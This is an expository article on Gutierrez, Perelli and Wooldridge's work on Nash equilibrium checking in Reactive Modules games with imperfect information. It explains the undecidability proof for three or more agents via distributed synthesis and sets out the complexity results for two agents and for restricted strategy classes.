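# Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge on Reactive Modules Games with Imperfect Information

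## Modelling a system whose agents see only some of its variables

Equilibrium checking is a method for predicting how a computer system will behave when it consists of several programs, called agents, that each pursue their own goal. The analyst looks for the system's Nash equilibria, which are combinations of behaviour in which no agent could do better by changing only its own part. Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge, in *Imperfect Information in Reactive Modules Games*, ask whether a computer can still carry out this check when the agents see only part of the system. Their main result is that, with three or more agents, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system has a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm does exist for two agents, and for larger systems if the agents may follow only certain simple strategies. Earlier work had already supplied an algorithm for any number of agents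 that all see everything, so the difficulty comes from the hidden variables.

Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge were computer scientists at the University of Oxford when they wrote this work. *Imperfect information in reactive modules games* first appeared in 2016 as a paper at KR, a conference on knowledge representation and reasoning, held that year in Cape Town. The 2018 journal version, published under the same title in *Information and Computation*, adds full proofs, results on iterated Boolean games (a simpler class of games in which agents may set their variables however they like at every step), and answers to two further questions about equilibria, E-NASH and A-NASH.

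### From model checking to equilibrium checking

Model checking is the standard automated way to verify a finite system. An engineer supplies a description of the system and a property it should have, such as never crashing. A program then checks whether every possible run has the property, and usually produces a counterexample if one does not.

This procedure requires a single specification for the whole system. In *Rational Verification*, Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016) argue that systems of agents with different owners don't have one, because each owner gives their own agent its specification. They add that some runs are possible in principle but will never occur, because an agent would have to act against its own goal to produce them. In their example, eBay auctions have a fixed deadline, so bidders hold back their bids until the last moment, a practice known as sniping. Someone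 who modelled the auction rules but ignored what bidders want would see that sniping was possible, with no reason to expect it.

In equilibrium checking, the analyst asks what the system could do if the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, rather than what it could do under any strategies. This requires the agents' goals as an extra input.

### Variables, visibility and guarded commands

Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge describe systems in Reactive Modules, a modelling language that Alur and Henzinger published in 1999 and that the model checkers MOCHA and PRISM use. The paper uses only a small subset, the Simple Reactive Modules Language, and adds a limit on what each agent can see.

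The state of a system consists of the values of a finite set Φ of Boolean variables. Each variable belongs to exactly one agent, and only that agent can change it. Agent i controls the variables Φᵢ and has a visibility set Visᵢ, which contains Φᵢ and any other variables the agent can read. Information is perfect if every agent's visibility set is the whole of Φ, and imperfect otherwise. An agent either reads a given variable correctly at every step or never reads it.

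An agent's options are guarded commands, each with a condition (the guard) and an update, as in "if x and y are both true, set x to false and y to true". The guard and any formula that supplies a new value may mention only variables that the agent sees. A true guard makes its command available, and an agent with several available commands chooses which to use. If no guard is true, the agent's variables keep their values. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge (2017), in *From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking*, illustrate the notation with a module called "toggle", which controls a single variable x. Two initial commands let x start as true or as false. After that, one command makes x false when it is true, and another makes it true when it is false, so the agent chooses only the starting value.

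A system operates in synchronous rounds. In the first round, each agent picks one of its initial commands. In every later round, each agent reads the current values of the variables it can see and picks an available command. All updates in a round take effect together, so no agent can react to a choice another agent makes in the same round. The resulting infinite sequence of values is called a run.

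Such a description is compact, which is convenient for the modeller, but analysing it takes a lot of computation. Thirty variables fit on a page but allow more than a billion combinations of values.

### Goals, strategies and Nash equilibrium

Each agent has a goal, which is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- Xφ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
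- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.
- Fφ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- Gφ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.

The requirement that a system never crashes is written G¬crash. Combining two operators gives GFφ, which means that φ holds infinitely often, so at any point in the run φ will hold again later. A run either satisfies a goal or fails it, so agents in this model do not prefer a near miss to a complete failure, or an early success to a late one.

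A strategy for an agent is a finite-state machine σᵢ = (Qᵢ, qᵢ⁰, δᵢ, τᵢ) that determines the agent's choices during a run. It has a finite set of internal states Qᵢ, a starting state qᵢ⁰, a transition function δᵢ and an output function τᵢ. The current internal state fixes the values of the agent's own variables through τᵢ. The machine then reads the visible variables, and δᵢ gives its next internal state. The agent's guarded commands must allow every output. Internal states can record what happened earlier, so an agent that sees few variables may still have a long memory. However, it can respond to a hidden variable only through that variable's effects on visible ones.

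The strategies are deterministic, so a combination σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ), with one strategy per agent, produces exactly one run, ρ(σ). The combination is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i whose goal γᵢ fails on ρ(σ), the goal still fails no matter which other strategy agent i switches to while the other agents keep theirs. Agents whose goals already hold have nothing to gain by switching.

A system can have many equilibria or none. Suppose two agents each set one variable once, at the start. One wants the values to match, and the other wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, the loser would have won by choosing the other value, so this game, known as matching pennies, has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies.

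### Three questions and their cost

Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge study three yes-or-no questions about a game, meaning a set of modules together with the agents' goals:

- NONEMPTINESS: does the game have any Nash equilibrium?
- E-NASH: does a given LTL property φ hold on the run of at least one Nash equilibrium?
- A-NASH: does φ hold on the runs of all Nash equilibria?

E-NASH and A-NASH are dual problems, since φ holds in every equilibrium exactly when ¬φ holds in none. If a game has no equilibria, the answer to A-NASH is "yes" for every property, even a contradictory one, so a "yes" is informative only if the answer to NONEMPTINESS is also "yes".

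A question of this kind is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every possible input. Someone may still be able to settle particular cases by hand or with a method suited to them.

Decidable questions differ in how much time or memory they need as the input grows. Four classes matter for these games, and each contains the ones before it:

1. PSPACE: problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.
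2. NEXPTIME: problems that a computer can solve in exponential time if it may guess a solution and then only has to check it.
3. EXPSPACE: problems that need at most an exponential amount of memory.
4. 2EXPTIME: problems that a computer can solve in doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

The last of these grows very quickly with the size of the input. For an input of size 10, 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰ has more than 300 digits. Nobody has proved that every class in the list is strictly larger than the one before it, although EXPSPACE is known to be strictly larger than PSPACE. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Ordinary model checking of LTL properties is PSPACE-complete, while NONEMPTINESS with perfect information is 2EXPTIME-complete, so adding goals and equilibria makes the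 problem much harder even when agents see every variable.

### Reasons for limiting what agents see

One reason to limit what agents see, despite that drawback, is realism. A simple component of a large system is unlikely to know the state of all the others, and Gutierrez and colleagues suggest that it might more plausibly see only the variables in its own goal.

Limiting what agents see also makes specifications smaller. In a system with thousands of Boolean variables, a strategy under perfect information has to cover every combination of their values, while an agent that sees ten variables faces only 1,024 combinations at each step. The designer therefore has smaller strategies to build, but checking for an equilibrium does not get easier. That check already takes a great deal of computation under perfect information, and hidden variables can make it undecidable.

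Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge also treat visibility as a design tool. Hiding variables can remove equilibria but never creates new ones, so a designer may be able to eliminate an unwanted outcome by changing what an agent sees, without changing its goal or commands.

### The casino example

Gutierrez and colleagues illustrate this with a small coin game, which they do not intend as a realistic specification. An agent called Casino picks a side of a coin, and another called Player then guesses which side it was. Player wins the round if the guess is correct, and otherwise Casino wins. They play forever, and each wants to win infinitely often, though not necessarily every round.

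Casino controls two variables, "turn" and c, the side of the coin. Player controls p, the guess. "Turn" starts as true. Whenever it is true, Casino chooses a value for c and sets "turn" to false; whenever it is false, Casino sets it back to true and leaves c alone. Player may choose p only when "turn" is false, and the new guess appears one step later. A round of the coin game therefore takes two steps of the system, and the goals are:

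- Player: GF(¬turn ∧ (c ↔ Xp))
- Casino: GF(¬turn ∧ ¬(c ↔ Xp))

The published goals use an implication, ¬turn → …, where the goals here use "and". Every run would satisfy both goals in their published form, because "turn" is true infinitely often and the implication holds whenever "turn" is true.

Suppose first that Player sees all three variables. Player can then copy the coin with a machine that has two internal states, one for heads and one for tails. When "turn" is false the machine moves to the state that matches c, and when "turn" is true it stays where it is. Two rounds of the game might go as follows:

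| Step | turn | c | p | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | heads | heads | Starting values |
| 1 | false | tails | heads | Casino picks tails |
| 2 | true | tails | tails | Player copies and wins |
| 3 | false | heads | tails | Casino picks heads |
| 4 | true | heads | heads | Player copies and wins |

Casino loses every round and would do so with any other strategy, while Player's goal holds. Neither agent can improve its position, so this is a Nash equilibrium, although an unlikely one in a real casino. The game has other equilibria in which both goals hold. For example, if Player always guesses heads and Casino alternates between heads and tails, they take turns winning.

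Player now sees only its own variable p and "turn", which has to stay visible because Player's guards test it. The earlier suggestion that an agent should see the variables in its own goal would not help here, because Player's goal mentions c, which Casino wants to hide.

The copying machine reads c, so Player can no longer use it. Since "turn" alternates the same way on every run, Player learns nothing about the coin from what it sees. Each of Player's remaining strategies amounts to a fixed list of guesses, which eventually repeats because the machine is finite. Casino could switch to a machine that plays the opposite of that list and win every round, so no combination of strategies in which Casino's goal fails can be an equilibrium.

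Player's goal also holds in every equilibrium, even though Player guesses blind. In a Nash equilibrium, Player cannot gain by changing strategy while Casino's strategy stays fixed. Casino's strategy is a deterministic machine, so some list of guesses is right every time, and Player can follow that list without seeing the coin. If Player's goal failed, Player could achieve it by switching to that list, so the original strategies would not be an equilibrium.

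The remaining equilibria are those in which both agents win infinitely often, such as constant heads against an alternating coin. The answer to NONEMPTINESS is "yes" whether or not Player sees the coin. Hiding the coin changes the answer to E-NASH from "yes" to "no" for the property that Casino's goal fails, and the answer to A-NASH from "no" to "yes" for the property that both goals hold.

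## Why no algorithm works for three or more agents

With perfect information, NONEMPTINESS is in 2EXPTIME for any number of agents, as Gutierrez and colleagues showed in 2017. When some variables are hidden, it is still in 2EXPTIME for two agents but becomes undecidable for three.

### Two agents blocking a third

If an agent's goal fails in an equilibrium, the other agents' strategies must together prevent that goal from being achieved, whatever the agent does. With perfect information, the other agents all see the same things, so they can act as if they were one agent. Chatterjee and Doyen (2014), in *Games with a Weak Adversary*, note that under perfect observation a game between two groups reduces to a game between two players.

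Blockers with different views cannot merge in this way. Each must act only on what it sees, but their actions must still fit together. Whether two such agents can block a third is a question of distributed synthesis, the problem of building several components that each have a partial view and together guarantee a property. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that this problem is undecidable.

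### Distributed synthesis

Their proof needs only an environment and two processes. The environment can set two variables, a and b, to any values. Process C reads a and sets c, while process D reads b and sets d. Neither process can read the other's input or output. An engineer supplies an LTL specification φ over the four variables and asks for two finite-state programs, one per process, that make φ true whatever the environment does.

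Some specifications are easy to judge. If c must always equal a, process C can copy its input, but no program can make c always equal b, because process C never sees b. The difficulty comes from specifications that relate the two outputs to each other.

In *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (2005), Finkbeiner and Schewe show how to translate any Turing machine, an abstract computer with an unlimited tape, into a specification that the two processes can meet exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm for distributed synthesis would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every Turing machine whether it eventually halts, and no algorithm can do that.

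The specification requires each process to wait for a start signal on its input and then print the whole computation of M as a series of snapshots of the tape and the machine's state. LTL cannot directly compare one snapshot with the next in a single printout, since snapshots can grow without limit. But it can compare, symbol by symbol, two snapshots that the processes print at the same time. So the specification fixes the first two snapshots and requires that if one process prints a snapshot while the other prints its correct successor, the second process's next snapshot must also be the correct successor of the first's.

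Suppose process C has printed five correct snapshots and might now print a false sixth. The environment could have started process D later, so that D prints snapshot 4 while C prints snapshot 5. D will print snapshot 5 next, so the rule requires C to print the true snapshot 6. C does not see b and cannot detect whether this is happening, so it must print the true snapshot every time. The same reasoning applies to every later snapshot and to process D.

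The specification also requires both processes to print M's halting symbol infinitely often. If M halts, the printout is finite, and a finite program can produce it and then repeat the halting symbol forever. If M runs forever, a correct printout never contains that symbol.

This argument fails if process D also sees a. D would then know how the two printouts line up, and could print false snapshots whenever the rule did not apply. Finkbeiner and Schewe show that the problem is decidable for this system. They define an information fork as a pair of processes that receive information from the environment, where neither can fully work out what the other received. An algorithm exists for an architecture exactly when the architecture contains no information fork. Forks can be hard to spot. For example, a ring of five processes that pass messages in both directions has one, but a ring of four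 does not.

Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2020) point out in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* that the problem is undecidable even for the simple goal Fp, where two agents with different views only need to make p true once. In that case the complexity lies in the system's rules rather than in the goal.

### Stretching each step into several rounds

Gutierrez and colleagues prove their main theorem by turning each distributed synthesis problem into a game that has a Nash equilibrium exactly when the problem has a solution. They first have to handle a difference in timing, because all agents in a game update at once, while components in their version of the synthesis problem set their variables in turn. A process can therefore respond to an input within the same step in the synthesis problem, but not in a game.

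They therefore replace each step of the original system with k rounds, where k is the number of variables. They order the variables so that each one comes after those it depends on, and the guards allow the i-th variable to change only in the i-th round. A separate module, the counter, tracks the current round using variables that all the processes can see, much like "turn" in the casino. For the system above, k is 4, and the order a, b, c, d works.

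Here is a run with two variables, x and y, so k = 2. The variable "tick" is true whenever a step of the original run is complete.

| Time | tick | x | y | Original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | Step 0 |
| 1 | false | false | false | x has changed, y has not |
| 2 | true | false | true | Step 1 |
| 3 | false | true | true | x has changed |
| 4 | true | true | true | Step 2 (y stays true) |

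The specification has to change to match. In the original run, Xy holds at step 0, because y is true at step 1. In the stretched run y only becomes true at time 2, so the formula must be XXy. Likewise, "x or y is true" holds at all three original steps but fails at time 1, so the translated formula has to ignore moments without a tick. Gutierrez and colleagues define a translation τ that leaves variables and the ordinary logical operators alone and changes the two operators about time:

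- τ(Xφ) = Xᵏ τ(φ), that is, k "next" operators in a row.
- τ(φ U ψ) = (tick → τ(φ)) U (tick ∧ τ(ψ)).

They prove that a run satisfies φ exactly when its stretched version satisfies τ(φ).

### The goals, and a game of matching pennies

The game has a module for each component of the original system, the counter, and two more agents, called Matcher and Mismatcher here. Matcher and Mismatcher each set one variable at the start and can never change it.

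| Agent | Controls | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | a, b | ¬τ(φ) |
| Process C | c | τ(φ) |
| Process D | d | τ(φ) |
| Counter | the turn variables | always satisfied |
| Matcher | u | τ(φ) ∨ (u ↔ v) |
| Mismatcher | v | τ(φ) ∨ ¬(u ↔ v) |

If the synthesis problem has a solution, the game has a Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the two processes use the programs from the solution, and the other agents use any of their strategies. The specification holds, so every agent except the environment reaches its goal. The environment cannot improve its position, because the programs guarantee the specification against anything it does.

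Now suppose the game has an equilibrium. If the specification failed in it, Matcher and Mismatcher would be playing matching pennies, which has no equilibrium. So the specification holds, and the environment's goal fails. Since this is an equilibrium, the environment cannot make the specification fail by changing only its own strategy. The processes' strategies therefore guarantee the specification, so they solve the synthesis problem.

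Without Matcher and Mismatcher, the second half of the proof would fail. The game could have an equilibrium in which the specification is false and neither process can make it true by changing only its own strategy, so we could not infer from the existence of an equilibrium whether the synthesis problem has a solution.

This version has six agents, but three are enough. The environment can take over the counter, whose moves are forced anyway. Process C takes over u and Matcher's goal, and process D takes over v and Mismatcher's goal. If the specification fails, one of the two processes is losing at matching pennies and can win by changing the variable it controls, u or v. No other agent sees that variable, so the rest of the run stays the same. NONEMPTINESS is therefore undecidable for three agents, and also for any larger number, since one can always add idle agents.

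### Removing the guards

Gutierrez and colleagues prove the same result for iterated Boolean games, which have no guards. The guards that make agents wait their turn in the construction are therefore not the cause of the problem. An iterated Boolean game can be written as modules whose guards are always true, although an agent with ten variables would need 1,024 commands, one for each combination of values.

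The proof moves the rules from the modules into the goals. Each module gets an LTL formula that holds exactly when the agent behaves as its guards would have required. Each process's goal is now to satisfy both the specification and its own rules. Matcher and Mismatcher both achieve their goals if the specification and everyone's rules hold, and otherwise they play matching pennies. An equilibrium is therefore possible only if all the agents follow the rules.

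The published proof needs a small correction. It gives the environment the goal ¬τ(φ), which doesn't require the environment to follow its own rules. Suppose the specification is that c always equals a. The environment could wait until process C had copied a and then change a just before the tick. It could always make the specification fail this way, so the game would have no equilibrium, even though the synthesis problem has an easy solution. If the environment's goal also includes its own rules, it gains nothing by breaking them.

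### E-NASH, A-NASH and related problems

The other two questions about equilibria are whether some equilibrium has a given property (E-NASH) and whether every equilibrium does (A-NASH). Both are also undecidable, because an algorithm for either would decide NONEMPTINESS. If the property is "true", the answer to E-NASH is "yes" exactly when the game has an equilibrium. If the property is "false", the answer to A-NASH is "yes" exactly when the game has none.

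Gutierrez and colleagues also reduce E-NASH to NONEMPTINESS. They add two agents that play matching pennies unless the property holds, which removes every equilibrium where the property fails. This reduction doesn't extend the two-agent algorithm to E-NASH, because it turns a two-agent game into a four-agent game.

Analysts often want to know whether a game has an equilibrium in which particular agents succeed, called a constrained equilibrium. The proof that this question is undecidable doesn't need matching pennies. It gives both processes the specification as their goal and gives the environment its negation. An equilibrium in which the processes succeed then exists exactly when the synthesis problem has a solution. The same argument covers games with partial monitoring, where agents receive only limited signals about each other's moves, as long as those signals can give two agents views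 as different as those of C and D.

Filiot, Gentilini and Raskin (2018) found the same threshold in a different kind of game. Their agents take turns moving on a finite graph, and each agent's goal depends on which positions the play visits infinitely often. Such games always have an equilibrium when agents have perfect information. But when agents have partial views, whether one exists is decidable in exponential time for two agents and undecidable for more than two.

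Filiot and colleagues also studied rational synthesis, in which a designer builds one agent, the system, to reach its goal assuming that the other agents behave rationally, meaning that they play a Nash equilibrium. This problem is undecidable for more than three agents if all of them may have partial views. If only the system has a partial view and the others see everything, the problem is decidable in exponential time for any fixed number of agents. A single agent with a limited view therefore does not make the problem undecidable in their games. This is similar to the blocking problem, where the difficulty comes from agents whose views differ.

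### Settling particular games

Even with three or more agents, a program can find an equilibrium in any game that has one. Strategies are finite machines, so the program can list every combination of them in order of size and check each in turn. It first computes the run that the machines produce and tests each agent's goal on it. For every agent whose goal fails, it then uses ordinary model checking to determine whether any run that the other machines allow would satisfy that goal. If no such run exists for any of these agents, the combination is an equilibrium.

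Finkbeiner and Schewe suggest a similar search for distributed synthesis, but theirs needs to cover only enough processes to remove every information fork. Once the programs for those processes are fixed, their algorithm can construct the rest.

If the game has no equilibrium, the search never ends, and the analyst can never tell whether a slightly larger machine would have worked. The same search can confirm a "yes" to E-NASH by finding an equilibrium with the property, and a "no" to A-NASH by finding one without it.

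It follows that no algorithm can compute, from the description of a game, a safe limit on the size of the strategies to try. With such a limit, the search could answer "no" after trying every strategy within it, and NONEMPTINESS would be decidable. For any computable limit, some games have equilibria only in strategies that need larger machines than the limit allows.

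## Deciding the restricted cases and what each costs

The undecidability proof requires at least three agents and strategies of unlimited size. Gutierrez and colleagues make the problem decidable by allowing either only two agents or only simple strategies.

### Why a deviating agent gains nothing from seeing more

In the casino, Player could beat any fixed Casino strategy with just a list of guesses, without seeing the coin. The same holds for any agent that considers switching strategy while the others keep theirs, because each possible switch leads to exactly one run and the agent only has to play its own part in that run.

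The paper's lemma shows that an agent can replay its part of a run using a myopic strategy, which plays a fixed sequence and ignores everything the agent sees. All the machines are finite, so the run consists of a finite opening followed by a loop, and the strategy can use one internal state for each position in the opening and the loop.

The proof does not account for the guards, which a strategy must obey in every situation, including those that never arise. Suppose an agent may change x only while another agent's variable y is true. A myopic machine that changes x at step 5 would do so whether or not y were true. It is therefore not a legal strategy, even if y is true at step 5 of the run in question.

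Berthon and colleagues prove a similar lemma with a strategy that avoids this problem. The agent follows the planned run as long as its observations match that run, and otherwise takes some fixed action. In a game with guards, the fallback can be any action the guards allow. The agent can always tell which actions those are, because its guards mention only variables it sees. The other agents never change their strategies, so the observations always match and the agent never needs the fallback.

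Seeing more can still help an agent block another agent's goal, because the blocker has to react to what the other agent does. But a strategy that blocks an opponent with a partial view also blocks one that sees everything. A search for a blocking strategy can therefore treat the opponent as all-seeing and account only for the blocker's limited view. With two agents, each potential deviator faces a single blocker, so there is no need to coordinate blockers with different views.

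### The algorithm for two agents

In any equilibrium of a two-agent game, both agents achieve their goals, neither does, or exactly one does. The algorithm tests for each possibility and answers "no" if every test fails. Below, Rᵢ is an LTL formula that holds on a run exactly when agent i obeys its guarded commands.

An equilibrium that satisfies both goals exists exactly when some run satisfies γ₁ ∧ γ₂ ∧ R₁ ∧ R₂. The agents can then follow that run, and neither can gain by deviating from it.

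For an equilibrium where both goals fail, each agent needs a strategy that makes the other's goal fail whatever the other does. Agent 2 must guarantee R₁ → (¬γ₁ ∧ R₂), and agent 1 must guarantee R₂ → (¬γ₂ ∧ R₁). Any such pair of strategies is an equilibrium, so the algorithm can search for the two separately.

If only agent 2 achieves its goal, agent 2's strategy must block γ₁ on every run, and γ₂ must hold on at least one run that the strategy allows. LTL cannot express "at least one run", so this test uses CTL*, a logic that adds A ("on every run") and E ("on some run"):

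A(R₁ → (¬γ₁ ∧ R₂)) ∧ E(R₁ ∧ γ₂)

Given such a strategy, agent 1's goal fails whatever it does, so it has no reason to deviate from the run where γ₂ holds. A second test, with the agents' roles swapped, covers the case where only agent 1 achieves its goal.

The published version of this test is A R₁ → (E γ₂ ∧ A ¬γ₁ ∧ A R₂), which is too weak. Here A ranges over all runs, including those on which agent 1 breaks its rules. If the rules forbid anything, A R₁ is false and the implication is true for any strategy. The algorithm then reports an equilibrium even in games that have none.

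### A game where one agent's view decides the answer

Suppose agent 1 controls p and agent 2 controls q, and each can set its variable freely at every step. Agent 1's goal is p ↔ Xq, so it wants q at step 1 to equal p at step 0. Agent 2's goal is p ↔ X¬q, so it wants these two values to differ.

If each agent sees only its own variable, all the tests fail:

- Both goals cannot hold, because they contradict each other.
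- Both goals cannot fail either, because one of them holds on every run.
- Agent 2 cannot block agent 1. Its value for q at step 1 doesn't depend on p, so agent 1 can choose p to match.
- Agent 1 cannot block agent 2. It has to choose p first, and agent 2 can then be using a strategy that sets q to the opposite value.

The game therefore has no equilibrium. If agent 2 can see p, it can read p at step 0 and set q to the opposite at step 1. This blocks agent 1's goal on every run and achieves agent 2's, so the game now has an equilibrium. Letting agent 1 see q instead would change nothing, because agent 1 chooses the value of p that matters before agent 2 sets the relevant value of q.

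### The cost with two agents

NONEMPTINESS for two agents is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as with perfect information. The upper bound relies on Kupferman and Vardi's result that synthesis from a CTL* formula is 2EXPTIME-complete whether the component has complete or incomplete information.

Gutierrez, Perelli and Wooldridge prove the lower bound by turning LTL synthesis into a game with two agents and five variables, all visible to both agents. Agent 1 is the component that should guarantee a formula φ. If φ holds, agent 1 can win by setting a spare variable to true, and if φ fails, the agents play matching pennies. The game has an equilibrium exactly when agent 1 can guarantee φ.

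Hidden variables seem to add no complexity here because the problem is already so hard without them. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) compares perfect and imperfect information in games whose input lists every position explicitly. In these games, deciding whether a player can force the play to reach a target takes polynomial time with perfect information but is EXPTIME-complete with imperfect information. The two-agent games of Filiot and colleagues, also played on an explicit graph, have the same exponential complexity.

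### Strong Nash equilibrium

Even in a Nash equilibrium, a group of agents might gain by changing their strategies together. Suppose agent 1 controls p, agent 2 controls q, and both want p ∧ q. If both variables are false, neither agent can achieve the goal alone, so this is an equilibrium. A strong Nash equilibrium rules it out by requiring that no group can change strategies so that every member achieves a goal it was missing.

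A two-agent game has a strong Nash equilibrium exactly when it has an ordinary one. If an equilibrium is not strong, neither agent can be achieving its goal, and both could achieve their goals by changing strategies together. Those new strategies form a strong equilibrium. The same algorithm therefore decides whether either kind of equilibrium exists, and the problem remains 2EXPTIME-complete for strong equilibria.

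This argument doesn't work for larger games. Suppose four agents each set one variable at the start. Agents 1 and 2 want p₁ = p₃ and p₂ = p₄, while agents 3 and 4 want both pairs to differ. If all four variables are true, agents 3 and 4 fail, but neither can make both pairs differ alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. No strong equilibrium exists, because whatever the values are, at least one of the two teams is failing and could succeed by changing one or both of its variables.

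Checking for strong equilibria may still be no harder than checking for ordinary ones. *Multi-Player Games with LDL Goals over Finite Traces* (2020) finds this for games with any number of agents, full visibility and goals about finite runs.

### Memoryless strategies

A memoryless strategy is a table that lists an agent's next move for every combination of values the agent can see. If an agent controls one variable and sees three, its table has 8 rows, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. If it sees ten, the table has 1,024 rows and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables. The guards may rule out some of these tables.

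With this restriction, NONEMPTINESS is NEXPTIME-complete for any number of agents. The procedure guesses a table for each agent, then checks whether the tables form an equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Games with Partial Observation* (2014) uses the same method for networks of identical agents, where a guess for one agent also fixes the strategies of the others.

The hardness again comes from two agents with different views. The paper reduces from a problem in which one player sets two groups of variables, X₁ and X₂. Two opponents then respond as a team, but one sees only X₁ and the other only X₂. Deciding whether the team can always make a given formula false is NEXPTIME-complete. This proof needs three agents, and the paper leaves open whether the same hardness holds for two.

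Memoryless strategies are a fair model for a component that reacts only to current readings. They are less restrictive than they sound, because an agent sees its own variables and can store information in a spare one.

### Which deviations count

The paper requires only the equilibrium strategies to be memoryless and lets an agent deviate to any strategy, but its checking algorithm tries only memoryless deviations. The algorithm tries these one by one, and the proof relies on there being exponentially many, when there are doubly exponentially many.

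Ordinary model checking solves both problems, as it does when searching for equilibria of particular games. Here it takes exponential time and covers every deviation, so the NEXPTIME bound holds for the definition in the text.

The choice of definition can change the answer. Suppose one agent, Setter, picks a value for y at the start. Another agent, Guesser, controls x and sees nothing else. If y starts as true, Guesser needs x to be false at steps 1 and 2 and true at step 3. If y starts as false, Guesser needs the opposite values. Setter wants Guesser to fail.

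Guesser cannot win with a memoryless strategy. To play false, false, true, Guesser would have to leave x false after step 1 and make it true after step 2, but a memoryless strategy always makes the same move when x is false. Every combination of memoryless strategies is therefore an equilibrium if only memoryless deviations count, but none is if all deviations count, because Guesser could switch to a machine that counts steps and plays the right values. The paper's two-step version of this game doesn't work as an example, because Guesser can win it with the memoryless strategy of flipping x at every step.

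*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that in some other games, if agents see the full history and the opponents use only the last K steps of it, an agent can also respond optimally using only the last K steps. This result does not extend to LTL goals, because a goal can itself require counting, even against an opponent with no memory.

If a memoryless equilibrium withstands every deviation, including those that use memory, it is also an equilibrium of the unrestricted game. Finding one therefore shows that the answer to NONEMPTINESS is "yes", even for three or more agents. This doesn't follow if the equilibrium is only known to withstand memoryless deviations. Under either definition, if no memoryless equilibrium exists, the agents might still reach an equilibrium by using more memory.

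### Polynomially bounded strategies

Here each agent may use memory, but the size of its machine is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the game. NONEMPTINESS is then PSPACE-complete, the lowest complexity of the cases. The procedure guesses the machines, which fit in polynomial space, and checks whether any agent can improve.

The paper expresses the limit as a number of internal states. The procedure also needs a short description of the machine's transitions, because a full list would have an entry for every combination of state and visible values.

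The hardness proof reduces from the problem of checking an LTL formula on a single infinite word, compressed as blocks with repetition counts. A set of modules generates the word, and two other agents play matching pennies if the formula fails, so an equilibrium exists exactly when the word satisfies the formula. The proof involves no hidden variables or difficult choices.

The paper presents the size limit as a form of bounded rationality, and the limit suits software that has to run on limited hardware. The paper's procedure also limits the size of deviations, so Guesser's problem returns if the delay is longer than the machine can count. A modeller could instead allow deviations of any size and still stay within polynomial space, because checking them is again ordinary model checking.

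### Myopic strategies

A myopic strategy is a fixed sequence of moves, so no agent reacts to any other. The question is then whether there are sequences, one per agent, such that every agent either achieves its goal or could not achieve it with any other sequence. Quantified LTL, which adds "for some sequence of values" (∃) and "for every sequence of values" (∀) to LTL, can state this directly. If Φᵢ stands for the variables of agent i, the condition is:

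∃Φ₁ … ∃Φₙ ⋀ᵢ (Rᵢ ∧ (γᵢ ∨ ∀Φᵢ (Rᵢ → ¬γᵢ)))

The published formula instead lists every possible set of winners and places the modules' rules outside the quantifiers, where they don't constrain the chosen sequences. The version above is exact if each agent's guards contain only its own variables. Otherwise, one agent's deviation could make another agent's planned move illegal.

Formulas with this pattern of quantifiers can be decided in EXPSPACE, and NONEMPTINESS for myopic strategies is EXPSPACE-complete. The hardness proof turns any formula of the form "for some x, for every y, ψ" into a game where one agent controls x and wants ψ, and another controls y and wants ¬ψ. Two more agents play matching pennies if ψ fails.

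Myopic strategies, which ignore all information, have a higher upper bound than memoryless ones because a myopic machine can have any number of internal states, so its sequence can be very long before it repeats. The number of rows in a memoryless table is fixed by what the agent sees.

Myopic strategies are a fair model for components that follow a preset schedule, or for agents whose observations give them no information, like Player once the coin is hidden. Restricting deviations makes no difference here, because a fixed sequence can produce any run an agent could reach by deviating. As long as the guards allow that sequence, a myopic equilibrium is therefore also an equilibrium of the unrestricted game.

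### The results together, and what they leave out

These are the paper's results for NONEMPTINESS:

| Agents | Any finite-state strategy | Memoryless | Polynomially bounded | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Undecidable | NEXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Two | 2EXPTIME-complete | In NEXPTIME* | In PSPACE* | In EXPSPACE* |

\* Upper bound only: the paper does not show that the two-agent problem is as hard as the class allows.

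The two-agent algorithm decides NONEMPTINESS but not E-NASH, the question of whether some equilibrium satisfies a given property φ. The paper reduces E-NASH to NONEMPTINESS, but the reduction adds two agents, so the algorithm can't be applied to the resulting game.

The two-agent tests adapt directly when at least one goal holds, since it is enough to require φ on the run that the test looks for. When both goals fail, the two blocking strategies must also together produce a run that satisfies φ, so the algorithm can no longer search for them separately.

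Under the three strategy restrictions, E-NASH is no harder than NONEMPTINESS. The guess-and-check procedures can test φ on the run they produce, and the formula for myopic strategies can include φ as an extra condition.

### Games with chance

Restricting strategies is also a common remedy in games that involve chance. Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals*, study agents that each maximise the probability of achieving an LTL goal. They ask whether some equilibrium in deterministic strategies satisfies a given property with probability 1. This is undecidable for three agents, even if the agents take turns and see the whole game state. The proof encodes the counters of a simple computer in the probabilities of reaching certain outcomes, so it doesn't depend on hidden variables.

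With memoryless or polynomially bounded strategies, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. Memoryless strategies require less computation here than in Reactive Modules because the input lists every state, so the strategy tables are small by comparison. Hyland and colleagues apply the restriction to deviations as well. They also find that the problem remains undecidable for "myopic" strategies, meaning that agents see the states of the game but not each other's actions. Such agents can still react to what happens, unlike the myopic agents in the 2018 paper.

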